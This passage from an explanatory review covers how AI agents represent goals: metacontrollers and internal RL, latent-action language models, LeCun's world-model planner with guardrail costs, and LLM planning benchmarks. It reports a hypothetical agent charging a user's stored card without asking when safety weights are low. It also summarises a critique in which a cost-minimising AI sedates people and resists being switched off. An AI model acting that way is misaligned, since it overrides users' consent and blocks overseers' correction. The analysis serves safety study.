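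The researchers froze the network and trained one matrix for each subgoal, using labels for the subgoal the expert was pursuing at each step. They then switched these matrices on in the order the test task required. The agents had a high success rate on the longer, unfamiliar sequences, although the network itself had received no further training.

The controllers worked best near the middle layer, although the probe could still read the subgoal close to the output. A layer where researchers can read a goal is therefore not necessarily a good place to change it. Kobayashi and colleagues explain that the network needs several layers to turn a subgoal into a particular move. Near the output, the network has already done most of this, so a controller would have to correct the moves themselves. Near the input, the network has probably not yet computed a subgoal for the controller to change.

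### Learning subgoals without labels

In most real data, nobody has marked where one subgoal ends and the next begins. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore built a *metacontroller*, a second network that reads the middle-layer activations of the frozen first network and learns to produce the matrices itself. At each step it does the following:

1. An encoder proposes a *controller code*, a list of eight numbers, by drawing at random from a bell curve whose centre and width it has computed.
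2. A switching unit outputs a number β between 0 and 1.
3. The metacontroller mixes the proposal with the code already in force: new code = β × proposal + (1 − β) × old code.
4. A decoder turns the result into a matrix U, which acts on the activations as before.

When β is 0, the agent keeps the old code and continues towards the same subgoal. When β is 1, the proposed code replaces the old one. The switching unit therefore acts as an option's termination condition.

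During training, the encoder sees the whole recorded run, including what the agent does later. It needs this information because an agent's early moves don't reveal where it is going. However, an encoder that sees the future could also pack every upcoming move into the code, and the metacontroller would then learn nothing about subgoals. The training loss discourages this. Summed over all steps, it is:

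- loss = −log p(correct action) + α · KL(encoder's bell curve ‖ standard bell curve)

The first term falls as the predictions improve. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's bell curve is from a fixed standard one, and so limits how much information a proposal can contain. The constant α sets the strength of this limit. When β is 0, nothing uses the proposal, so the encoder can propose pure noise without increasing the loss. The loss is therefore lowest when the model sends an informative code at the start of a subgoal and then keeps it unchanged.

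The metacontroller learned to do roughly that. Its β settled near 0 or 1, and it jumped to 1 almost exactly when the recorded agent changed subgoal, even with the ant's continuous movements. This result depended on freezing the first network. When the researchers trained both networks together, the metacontroller usually switched once at the start of a run and never again, probably because the first network could then learn to turn a single code into an entire route, which made reusable parts unnecessary.

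The researchers also tested whether a code keeps its meaning in a new situation. They took codes that had been active when the ant reached a certain colour and injected them 30 steps into runs on other layouts. The ant then reached that colour in 36% of runs, compared with 23% without the injection. For transitions absent from the training data, injection raised the success rate from 10% to 24%. The codes influence where the ant goes, but most injections failed, perhaps partly because the codes came from noisy random draws.

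### Reinforcement learning on the codes

The encoder can't be used on a new task because it needs a recorded future as input, and a new task has none. Kobayashi and colleagues replace it with a policy that uses only the past, and they freeze everything else. The policy selects a code based on the middle-layer activations. The first network then makes moves under the resulting controller until β passes a threshold, when the policy selects another code. After a batch of attempts, an algorithm similar to group relative policy optimisation makes the codes from successful attempts more likely. The researchers call this *internal reinforcement learning* (internal RL).

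They compared it with four alternatives, including CompILE, a 2019 method that cuts recorded behaviour into segments and learns a code for each. CompILE works from raw observations instead of a trained network's activations, and its user must specify in advance the maximum number of segments and how often a new one is expected.

| Method | What it learns to choose | Result on the test tasks |
|---|---|---|
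| Ordinary fine-tuning | Every move | Too few successes to learn from |
| CompILE | Codes for segments | Success stays near zero |
| Internal RL, both networks trained together | Codes | Success stays near zero |
| Internal RL, new code at every step | Codes | Some early success, no improvement |
| Full internal RL | Codes that last until a switch | High success rate |

None of the four alternatives learned either task within a million attempts. Kobayashi and colleagues report success as learning curves, with the median of 30 runs for each method, and do not state final percentages. They also scale the ant's scores by the expert's. The expert completed the test task only 70% of the time, so a perfect score would mean success in about 70% of attempts.

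Ordinary fine-tuning failed even though it started from the same trained network. That network produced a successful sequence about once in a million attempts, so a batch of 1,024 attempts had about a 0.1% chance of containing a success. In a batch without one, every attempt scores zero, so none scores above average and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. If a random code instead selected each of the four grid subgoals equally often and always reached it, one attempt in 4⁶ = 4,096 would complete the six-part task, and about one batch in five would contain a success. This estimate is rough because the real codes are continuous and do not always work, but it shows how learning could get started.

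Finding a success is only half the problem, because the algorithm then has to work out which choices produced it. Kobayashi and colleagues compare two ways of training the policy that picks the codes. In simplified form, where r is the final reward, the updates are:

- through the moves: r × (a sum with one term for every move)
- through the codes: r × (a sum with one term for every switch)

Each term contains random noise. A run with 60 moves and six switches has 60 terms in the first sum and six in the second. The noise in the first sum grows with the number of moves, while the noise in the second depends only on how often the policy picks a code. However, the first method's terms contain more information about how a code should change. Internal RL therefore has the advantage when the codes are compact and last a long time. The version that picked a new code at every step supports this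 argument, since it sometimes succeeded early on but could not build on those successes.

### The limits of the toy worlds

Of the four conditions for an explicit goal, the controller code best meets persistence, because it stays in force until the switching unit ends it. People can also replace the code, which sometimes changes the agent's behaviour. The code is harder to read because it consists of eight unlabelled numbers, so the researchers had to watch where the ant went to learn what a code meant.

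The final goal is not explicit. The agent's observations don't include the order of colours that will earn the reward. The policy learns that order by trial and error and stores it in its weights, so an engineer who wanted a different order would have to retrain the policy. In the Lisbon example, the equivalent agent would have an inspectable state for "get a working card" but would have learned "book a flight to Lisbon" as a habit. An intention should also allow an agent to drop a subgoal that has become impossible, but Kobayashi and colleagues didn't test whether the switching unit does this.

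The results come from small networks trained from scratch on a grid and a simulated robot, with no natural language. Both settings suit the method because every task is a chain of a few distinct subgoals. The test tasks put familiar subgoals in a new order but did not require the agent to discover new ones. The first network learned useful representations even from experts that made random errors, but the metacontroller got worse at finding subgoals as the demonstrations got noisier, and most human writing is far messier than a shortest path across a grid.

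The researchers also tried several values of α and kept the one that later gave the best reinforcement learning results on the test task. They did the same for the alternatives, so the comparison is fair, but on a real task this selection would require extra training runs. They warn readers to interpret the results with care because the setup was so controlled, and they suggest studying reasoning in language models next.

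### Hidden actions in language models

*Controlling Large Language Model with Latent Actions* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) had already applied some of these ingredients to a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, using a method called CoLA. A *latent* action is a hidden choice that training discovers without labels. During training, one network uses the next token to infer which latent action would have led to it. The language model learns to take such an action as an extra input, and a policy learns to choose one. Reinforcement learning then adjusts only the policy, which selects from a small set of actions instead of a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens.

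After reinforcement learning, CoLA scored 42.4 on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, and the baseline scored 38.2. But CoLA already led 41.0 to 36.0 after supervised fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning on latent actions did not create the lead. Part of the lead may come from the additional pretraining CoLA needs, on 200 billion tokens that included mathematics and code. A version that searched over latent actions scored 68.2, but the search used value estimates learned from the scores of a separate 72-billion-parameter model, so that result does not reflect the benefit of latent actions alone.

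CoLA chooses a new action for every token. In Kobayashi and colleagues' terms, it resembles the version of internal RL that switches at every step, which failed to learn in their toy worlds. The closest work from 2026 mostly has the same limitation:

- *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy that reads the residual stream and amplifies one feature at each token. The features resemble the concept-like patterns that Anthropic used to trace planned rhymes, so a person can read a log of the interventions more easily than a list of controller codes.
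- *Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions* (2026) applies CoLA's three-part design to chat models that also accept images.
- In Sharma, Hoffmann and Namboodiri (2026), in *OLLM*, a model with 1.7 billion parameters has ten hidden options for each next token.

Sharma and colleagues report that OLLM scores about 70% on competition mathematics, compared with 51% for conventional fine-tuning. The 70% figure is an upper limit because it assumes that something picks the best option at every token, which would require information about the right continuation. They trained a policy to imitate the best choices but left reinforcement learning for later. Their options also last for only one token, so they have little in common with longer actions such as "walk to the station".

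One of their observations could help extend these choices over time. The model's predictions tended to be uncertain at the beginning of phrases and mathematical expressions, then nearly certain until the end. A metacontroller for text could perhaps switch codes at the uncertain points and keep the same code in between. *Internalizing LLM Reasoning via Discovery and Replay of Latent Actions* (2026) gives another reason to switch. A fixed steering vector that encourages a model to explore ideas may interfere later, when the model has to check its answer strictly.

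Other researchers build a hierarchy without adding hidden variables. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes evidence that models under reinforcement learning first consolidate low-level procedures and then improve their strategy. The method HICRA uses this finding by concentrating training on the tokens where a model plans. Another method, ArCHer, estimates the value of whole utterances in a dialogue while training a policy that picks tokens. An utterance is an action that lasts many steps, but its boundaries come from the conversation rather than from a learned switching unit.

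### Models that make a hidden choice before writing

Another group of designs builds the hidden choice into the language model from the start. *The Free Transformer* (Fleuret, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes film reviews. An ordinary transformer writes word by word without first choosing whether the review will be positive, so it has to estimate this from the words it has already written. One misleading early word can skew that estimate and the rest of the review. If the model could first choose "positive" or "negative" at random, it could base every later word on that choice.

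A small calculation shows what a model gains from being given a latent variable Z. Let Z be a fair coin flip, and let every symbol in a sequence copy Z with a 10% chance of error. A model given Z = 1 predicts that the next symbol is 1 with probability 0.9, regardless of the earlier symbols. A model given only one earlier symbol, a 1, must infer Z from it. It assigns Z = 1 a probability of 0.9, so it predicts that the next symbol is 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. It must update its estimate of Z after every symbol.

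The Free Transformer receives a 16-bit code for each token at its middle layer. During training, an encoder that sees the whole text picks codes that help reproduce it, and a penalty like the one in the metacontroller limits how much information the codes contain. When the model generates text, the codes are random. In a test on artificial strings, each string contained a block of repeated letters at an unpredictable position. With a limit of an eighth of a bit per token, the codes came to represent the block's position, and reusing the same codes put the block in nearly the same place each time. With a limit of eight bits per token, the encoder passed the entire string through the codes, and the model wrote nonsense when given random ones.

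Fleuret then trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, with a limit of half a bit. The table shows some of the final scores as percentages.

| Benchmark | Standard transformer | Free Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 59.2 | 62.3 |
| Common sense (CSQA) | 70.7 | 74.8 |
| Coding (HumanEval+) | 26.8 | 29.9 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 32.1 | 33.1 |
| Reading comprehension (RACE, harder set) | 47.3 | 46.3 |

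These gains are useful for about 3% more computation, though scores on several other benchmarks barely changed or got slightly worse. Scores can also be unstable. In shorter training runs, the common-sense score ranged from 29% to 45% depending on the information limit, compared with 36% for the standard model. Because the codes are random, what the Free Transformer commits to is arbitrary. A policy could in principle learn to choose the codes, as in internal RL, and Fleuret suggests combining the design with reinforcement learning.

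*Latent Thought Models with Variational Bayes Inference-Time Computation* (Kong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) represents the hidden choice as a set of "thought" vectors that guide a transformer decoder as it writes. During training, a fast process finds vectors that explain each text, while a slow process adjusts the decoder's weights across all texts. Kobayashi and colleagues see this as a first step towards their own approach in language and describe its results on reasoning benchmarks as promising. The model lacks their switching unit, which learns when to move from one hidden choice to the next.

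*Thinking Without Words* (2026) trains a model to write a short sequence of new "abstract tokens" before its answer, mainly to replace long written reasoning. These tokens have no meaning at first. A warm-up stage teaches the model to produce and use them, and reinforcement learning then improves the sequences. The tokens stay in the context, so the model can keep referring to them as it writes the answer, but a person reading them would learn much less than from a plan in English.

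*Large Concept Models* (Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues, 2024) describes a model from Meta that predicts a vector for the next sentence, and a separate decoder then turns that vector into words. The vectors come from SONAR, an existing system that represents sentences from up to 200 languages in a shared space. The researchers trained models with up to 7 billion parameters and tested them on summarising texts and expanding summaries. The main gain was in languages the model had not been trained on, where it outperformed ordinary language models of the same size.

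A vector can be close to the right one and still decode into the wrong sentence. *SONAR-LLM* (2025) addresses this by changing the training loss. The model still predicts a sentence vector, but during training a frozen decoder turns that vector into words, and the loss compares them with the real next sentence. In both designs, the vector describes only the next sentence. To keep working on the Lisbon booking, the model would still have to recover the goal from earlier sentences, much as an ordinary language model recovers it from earlier tokens.

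## Goals as a cost minimised with a world model

The agents that Kobayashi and colleagues trained held each subgoal in an identifiable place, but their final goal was a habit stored in the weights. Yann LeCun proposes a design that represents the final goal separately, as a cost function that assigns low numbers to outcomes the system should bring about and high numbers to the rest. The system predicts the outcomes of different actions and carries out the actions with the lowest predicted cost. A developer can change the goal by changing the cost function, without changing the trained networks.

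LeCun set out the idea in a 2022 position paper. Wollowski (2024) quotes in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* LeCun's hope for machines "whose behavior is driven by intrinsic objectives". LeCun has since left Meta to build world models at a start-up, AMI Labs. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he considers large language models a dead end.

### The case against language models

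LeCun's best-known argument is a short formula. In *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), a lecture at Harvard, he supposed that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability:

- P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 1%, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer is almost never correct. LeCun concluded that language models need a major redesign.

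The formula assumes that no later token can repair an earlier mistake. Models that correct themselves partway through an answer, as Patel described to Sutton, violate that assumption. LeCun has also changed his account of what the models can do. In 2024 he listed reasoning, planning and mathematics among the things they are not good for. By April 2026, in *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), he was asking why AI can write code and win the International Mathematical Olympiad but can't clear a dinner table or learn to drive in 20 hours.

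He also compares how much data children and models learn from. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times as much data through the eyes as a language model gets from text. In the 2026 lecture his figure for the optic nerve is ten times lower and his figure for text is higher, so the child has taken in only about a fifth more data than the model. That leaves his point about the kind of data, which is that people never write down most of what they know about objects and movement.

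LeCun describes language-model agents as predicting an action from the current state, with "no way to imagine the effect of actions", whereas AMI Labs' systems search for actions whose predicted effects accomplish the task. This overstates the difference, since a language-model agent can write down what it expects an action to do before taking it. But it doesn't have to write such a prediction, or choose the action with the best one. The search in LeCun's design always predicts the effects of the actions it considers and uses those predictions to choose among them.

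### The parts and the formula

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes six modules:

- **Perception** turns camera images and other input into a representation of the current state.
- **The world model** predicts the state that would follow an action.
- **The cost module** scores states.
- **The actor** searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest cost.
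- **Short-term memory** stores states and their costs.
- **The configurator** sets up the other modules for the task at hand.

All six modules are meant to be differentiable, so software can calculate how a small change to an action would change the cost, then adjust the action. The system also has a reactive mode (LeCun, 2022), in which a policy picks an action directly from the current state, much as a practised driver brakes without thinking.

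The cost module consists of a trainable critic and an intrinsic cost. According to *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, the intrinsic cost and the actor are the only modules that are not neural networks trained by gradient descent. People therefore have to write the intrinsic cost by hand.

In his lectures, LeCun divides the objective into a task cost, which measures the distance to the goal, and guardrail costs, which are "immutable" terms meant to ensure safety. The guardrails apply to every state along the way, because a robot that reaches the right place by knocking someone over has not behaved safely. For a plan of T actions, the actor solves:

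- minimise C_task(s_T) + w · [ C_guard(s₁) + … + C_guard(s_T) ] over the actions a₀, …, a_(T−1)
- with s₀ = Enc(x) and s_(t+1) = Pred(s_t, a_t)

Here x is the observation, Enc is perception and Pred is the world model. The weight w, which LeCun's diagrams leave out, sets how much safety counts relative to the task. Because the world is never fully predictable, he would also give the world model an extra input for what it can't predict, and have the actor plan for either the average case or the worst case.

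### Penalties and hard constraints

Suppose the booking agent has two plans. In plan A, the agent charges a card it found in the user's old emails, without asking, and books the flight at once. This plan has a task cost of 1 and a guardrail cost of 10. In plan B, the agent asks the user for a card and loses the cheapest fare while waiting. This plan has a task cost of 3 and a guardrail cost of 0.

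| Guardrail weight | Plan A | Plan B | Chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 10 = 11 | 3 + 0 = 3 | B |
| 0.1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 3 + 0 = 3 | A |

The two plans tie at a weight of 0.2, and below that the agent takes the card. A high weight doesn't always prevent this, because task costs also vary. If waiting meant missing the last affordable flight, plan B's task cost might be 12, and the agent would choose plan A even with equal weights.

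A hard constraint works differently:

- minimise C_task(s_T), using only plans where C_guard(s_t) ≤ limit at every step

With a limit of 0, the actor rejects plan A before comparing task costs, however low plan A's task cost is. If every plan breaks the limit, the actor has to stop or ask for help, whereas an actor with weighted penalties would go ahead with the plan that has the lowest total cost. But predictions are uncertain and nearly every useful action carries some risk, so a car that refused any plan with a predicted collision risk above zero would never drive.

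LeCun's descriptions fit both versions. In 2024 he had the actor minimise the guardrail costs along with the task cost, which suggests a penalty. In 2026 he wrote that guardrails "implement safety constraints". Calling them immutable doesn't show which version he means, because an agent can still choose a plan with a high, fixed guardrail cost. In the example, plan A's guardrail cost stayed at 10, and the agent chose plan A once the weight on that cost was low enough.

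### Replanning after every step

LeCun points out that this scheme is identical to model predictive control, an established engineering method. The controller plans several steps ahead, executes only the first, observes the result and plans again. This limits the damage from a wrong prediction, because the next plan starts from what actually happened. Bratman's agents save effort by sticking to a plan, whereas a model predictive controller keeps only its goal and computes a new plan at every step.

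Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, used the method to control a robot arm. They trained a video model on more than a million hours of internet video, then trained a smaller network on under 62 hours of robot recordings to predict what the arm's actions would do. They call the result V-JEPA 2-AC. The goal is a photograph of the desired outcome. If z and z_g represent the current camera image and the goal image, s is the position of the gripper and P is the world model, the cost is:

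- cost(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖ P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g ‖₁

The bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences, number by number. The controller minimises the cost as follows:

1. It draws 800 candidate action sequences at random from bell curves.
2. It uses the world model to predict where each would lead, and computes the cost.
3. It moves and narrows the bell curves to fit the best candidates.
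4. After ten rounds, it executes the first action of the average sequence, takes a new picture and starts again.

V-JEPA 2 predicts the representation of a future image rather than its pixels, a design that LeCun calls a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A JEPA can therefore leave out unpredictable details, such as every leaf on a tree, that a model generating video has to predict. But training can fail because the encoder can make prediction trivially easy by giving every image the same representation. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) prevents this by adding a single term to the training loss that pushes the representations to follow a bell curve in every direction.

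### From one level to several

In two laboratories absent from its training data, V-JEPA 2-AC moved the arm to a target position in every trial. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a model trained to imitate recorded actions, succeeded in 15% and 10% of trials. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose an action on one graphics card. A planner built on Cosmos, a model that generates video, took four minutes with a tenth as many candidate actions and never completed a pick-and-place task.

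However, Assran and colleagues had broken the task down in advance. They gave the robot three photographs, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place, and it moved on to the next photograph after a fixed number of steps. In the comparison with Cosmos, it planned only one action ahead. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

For longer tasks, LeCun proposes planning at several levels. His example is a trip from an office at New York University to Paris. The top level minimises the distance to Paris and predicts that the traveller should first be at the airport. Being at the airport becomes the goal of the level below, which plans to go down to the street and take a taxi. Search produces new subgoals for each goal, whereas the subgoals in Kobayashi and colleagues' networks came from recorded demonstrations.

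*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (HWM, 2026) tests a two-level planner on a real robot arm. The upper level searches over sequences of "macro-actions", each a list of four numbers that summarises a chunk of movement, and passes the first state it predicts to the lower level as a subgoal. Given only a photograph of the final state, V-JEPA 2-AC without the upper level never succeeded at pick-and-place, while the two-level planner succeeded in 70% of trials with the cup and 60% with the box. Planning with one level fails because the arm must first move away from its position in the goal image to fetch the object, which raises the cost.

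The same experiment gives less support to LeCun's contrast between planning and predicting actions. π0.5-DROID, which maps images and a written instruction directly to actions, did about as well as the world-model system with the cup, succeeding in 68% of trials, but succeeded in only 36% with the box. It had about 77 times as much training data, so world models may be able to learn from less.

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver et al., 2026), by a team that includes LeCun and other AMI Labs researchers, gave each level its own representation. In a maze with a simulated four-legged robot, the upper levels tracked the robot's position but lost much of the detail about its legs, which move too fast to predict far ahead. Using three levels instead of one raised success from 18% to 73% and took less computation, but adding a fourth lowered success to 63%. On a block-pushing task, adding even a third level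 lowered performance, probably because the recordings were too short to train it. The team also tested the method on video of real robots, comparing its plans with the recordings but not running a robot.

### Subgoals the planner can reach

An upper level can propose a subgoal that the lower level cannot reach. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a drawer blocked by a cup. HWM aims for an open drawer and pulls against the cup. In the paper's planner, RS-JEPA, the upper level learns from practice to predict where the lower level will end up if it pursues a given subgoal. After failed attempts to open the blocked drawer, it predicts that pulling will leave the drawer shut, so it assigns a lower cost to moving the cup first.

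The table shows results on LIBERO-Long, a set of long tasks for a simulated robot arm. Metro-WM takes its subgoals from stored images of earlier experience.

| Planner | Success (%) | Time per decision (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC | 11.6 | 1,591 |
| HWM | 20.3 | 636 |
| H-JEPA | 24.0 | 781 |
| Metro-WM | 37.2 | 210 |
| RS-JEPA | 50.7 | 121 |

He and colleagues gave every method the same number of practice episodes. When they replaced RS-JEPA's upper level with an ordinary world model and left the rest unchanged, the success rate fell to 27.4%. RS-JEPA's advantage was smaller on LIBERO's three other sets of tasks. It scored 61.0% on LIBERO-Goal, compared with 42.7% for V-JEPA 2-AC, and Metro-WM did slightly better than RS-JEPA on LIBERO-Object. On a real robot arm, RS-JEPA opened the blocked drawer in 12 of 20 trials, compared with 3 for V-JEPA 2-AC and 4 for HWM. Over six tasks, RS-JEPA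 succeeded in 64 of 120 trials and V-JEPA 2-AC in 24.

These gains needed about 10,000 practice episodes for each set of simulated tasks and 360 on the real robot. Before practice, RS-JEPA scored 11.5% on LIBERO-Long, no better than planning without levels. Because the gains depended on so much practice, they don't show that such systems can solve new tasks at the first attempt, which LeCun expects them to do. Even with subgoals taken from successful demonstrations, the lower level completed only 61% of the tasks, so better subgoals alone won't solve the rest.

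Planning has become much faster. Maes and colleagues report that their model, which has 15 million parameters, produces a complete plan in under a second, up to 48 times faster than a planner that uses a large pretrained image model. They tested it on simulated tasks with short horizons. In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) trained one network to propose actions and predict their results. They report that planning was 32 times faster than with random search and that success on long-horizon tasks rose from 10.9% to 46.2%.

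The goal in these systems meets the four conditions for an explicit goal more clearly than anything found in a language model's activations. A person can look at the photograph or swap it for another, the planner keeps it for the whole task, and the search selects actions by comparing their predicted results with it. Instead of using a photograph, RS-JEPA can translate a written instruction into a representation of the finished scene, and it did almost as well that way. But the blocked drawer shows that a planner can have the right goal and still measure progress towards it badly. He et al. prove that a planner guided by distance between representations can get stuck even if its world model is perfect.

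### A language model as the world model

A photograph can't specify some goals, such as a confirmed booking for a flight that costs under £200 and lands before noon. For these goals, a language model could serve as the world model. The harness would describe the current state in words, propose possible actions and ask the model to predict the result of each. If the description says that the saved card has expired, the model might predict that trying to pay will fail, and that asking for another card will take an hour, during which the fare may rise. The harness could score these predictions and have the model predict further steps from the better one.

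*ICPRL* (2026) describes a related design for physical tasks. Its world model takes an observation and a proposed action, and returns a probability of success along with a prediction in ordinary language. The planner uses only the probability, and researchers use the text to analyse what the model expects. A second score measures how fragile an action is:

- stability(o, a) = average predicted probability of success over actions close to a

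For example, an action might have a 90% predicted chance of success while slightly different actions have 20%. Because real movements are never exact, a planner that also accounts for stability could instead choose an action with an 80% chance if similar actions have 75%.

LeCun rejects language models as world models because they predict tokens, which he thinks cannot capture continuous and noisy data such as video. This objection is reasonable for a robot arm but weak for booking a flight, where most of the relevant state is already text. In an office task, the greater danger is that the model makes a plausible but wrong prediction. If the same model also scores the outcomes, nothing catches the error until the agent has acted.

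### World models inside capable agents

LeCun's case assumes that a system without a separate world model has no world model at all. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent that is good at enough tasks must have a world model, even if it has no separate one. They consider an environment with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe and reach. P is the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible.

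For any agent that meets this standard with n greater than 1, an algorithm can work out an estimate P̂ of every transition probability just by observing which actions the agent chooses for different goals. The error is limited by:

- |P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof relies on giving the agent choices. In simplified form, someone could ask an agent to make 100 payments and use its first action to bet on whether more than k will go through. A competent agent bets on "more" when k is low and against it when k is high. If it switches at around k = 70, its behaviour shows that payments succeed about 70% of the time, even if no part of the agent was designed to store that figure.

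Suppose P is 0.5 and δ is 0.2. An agent that can handle 11 subgoals must encode P to within 0.25, and one that can handle 101 must encode it to within 0.08. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not encode anything about P. In an experiment with 20 states, they recovered accurate transition probabilities from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average.

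So a language-model agent that can reliably achieve many long goals in an environment has learned how that environment works, even if it has no module labelled "world model". The theorem doesn't establish that any existing agent is this reliable, and an agent that is good at writing software may have learned little about drawers and cups. The theorem also assumes that the agent can see the full state of its environment, which a booking agent can't. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents with an incomplete view.

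The result also partly supports LeCun. Richens and colleagues point out that if general agents must learn a world model anyway, there is less reason to avoid building one deliberately. They show that the agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses it to compare plans, as LeCun's actor does. An agent can also perform well while knowing very little about rare events. With the same δ and 101 subgoals, the formula allows an error of 0.005 in the estimated probability of an accident whose true probability is 0.001.

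### Who can write a safe cost

LeCun promises systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning changes a language model's tendencies, but an unfamiliar prompt may still bring out a different tendency. His architecture plans every action by minimising the same cost, which includes the guardrails. Engineers can read the guardrails and test them without retraining anything.

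*Yann LeCun A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this moves the difficulty into specifying the cost. The agent is "an optimizer by design", so it will exploit any gap between what the designers wrote and what they meant. In the post's example, a capable system that counts human pain as a cost could reduce it by keeping everyone sedated, and might resist being switched off because that would interrupt its work. Designers could add guardrails, but only against failures they had thought of. The post also asks whether the trained modules could develop aims of their own, which a well-written cost would not prevent.

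Another problem with LeCun's guardrails is that they score predicted states, and the search favours plans whose predictions are too optimistic. LeCun and colleagues give a formula for the size of this effect. If predictions have random errors of typical size σ, choosing the best of N candidates can make the chosen prediction too optimistic by up to σ√(2 ln N), which is about 3.7σ for the 800 candidates in V-JEPA 2-AC's search. They derive this for the cost of reaching a goal, but it should apply equally to a guardrail cost. A hard constraint doesn't help if the world model wrongly predicts that a plan is harmless.

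A guardrail also can't penalise something that the representation leaves out. H-JEPA's upper levels plan further ahead partly because they discard fast-changing detail, such as a hand moving into the path of a robot arm. LeCun would put guardrails at every level, so a lower level might still detect the danger, but only after the upper level had chosen a subgoal that led towards it.

LeCun is right in his reply that his architecture gives safety rules a definite place and applies them before every planned action, but it doesn't specify what the rules should be. The robot experiments provide no evidence on whether guardrails work, because V-JEPA 2-AC, HWM, H-JEPA and RS-JEPA all plan without one. They minimise the distance to a goal, and RS-JEPA adds only a penalty for subgoals whose predicted outcome is uncertain.

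## How well language models find plans for a stated goal

LeCun's planners search for the best actions by predicting where each one leads. A language model with a goal in its prompt can just write out a plan, but the plan may not work. Researchers in automated planning, a branch of AI much older than language models, test plans strictly by describing the task in a formal notation and having a program check every step.

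### A package from Paris to London

The standard notation for planning tasks is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998. A PDDL task has two files. The domain file defines the kinds of objects, the facts that can be true of them and the available actions. The task file specifies the particular objects, the starting state and the goal.

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses the example of a truck that delivers a package from Paris to London. Suppose the package and the truck both start in Paris. In plain words, the domain file could define these actions:

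| Action | Preconditions | Facts it adds | Facts it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | Package and truck are in the same city | Package is in the truck | Package is in that city |
| Drive | Truck is in one city, and a road leads to another | Truck is in the second city | Truck is in the first city |
| Unload | Package is in the truck, and the truck is in a city | Package is in that city | Package is in the truck |

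A state s is a set of facts. An action a is possible only if s contains all its preconditions, and it then produces a new state:

- s′ = (s − facts a removes) ∪ facts a adds

A plan is *valid* if every action is possible when its turn comes and the final state satisfies the goal. "Load, drive, unload" is valid, but "drive, load, unload" fails at the second step because the truck is in London and the package is still in Paris. A program called VAL checks both conditions and reports the first step that fails.

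Checking a plan is quick, but finding one can be very hard. A delivery problem with ten packages, five trucks and 20 cities has about 3 × 10²⁰ states, because each package can be in any city or truck and each truck can be in any city. Classical planners, which are programs written to find plans, search through such states using estimates of how far each one is from the goal.

### Why researchers concluded that language models could not plan

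*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) used PDDL to test language models. Its best-known tasks come from Blocksworld, where a hand moves one block at a time to rebuild stacks on a table. GPT-4 found valid plans for 34.3% of 600 small tasks, and the older InstructGPT-3 for 6.8%. Disguised versions of the tasks replace the names of actions and objects with misleading words or random strings. The disguise makes no difference to a classical planner, but GPT-4 solved fewer than 5% of the disguised tasks.

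Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) concluded in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that the models were retrieving something like a remembered plan rather than working one out. They noted that a model spends the same time on each token however hard the question is. They also thought that other researchers had mistaken knowledge about planning for planning. For example, a model can write a sensible outline for a wedding, but a clash between two of the steps can go unnoticed if nobody carries out the plan. The models could not reliably check their own work. When GPT-4 criticised its own answers to graph-colouring puzzles, its results got worse because it failed to recognise correct answers and replaced them.

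In their alternative, LLM-Modulo, the model proposes a plan, an outside checker such as VAL tests it, and software sends any errors back in the next prompt. Within 15 rounds, this raised success to 82% in Blocksworld and 70% in a package-delivery domain. Success was only about 10% in disguised Blocksworld, where the model rarely proposed anything close to a working plan. Any plan that passes the checker is correct according to the PDDL files, however unreliable the model is.

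The case against the models weakened in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, which writes long reasoning before it answers. The argument about time per token matters much less for such a model, because it can generate more tokens for a harder problem. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested it within a week for *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* The model solved 97.8% of the 600 Blocksworld tasks and 52.8% of the disguised ones, but only 23.6% of 110 larger tasks that needed at least 20 steps. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), by the same group, reports that putting o1 models in a loop with an external verifier improved the results further.

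### Frontier models against competition winners

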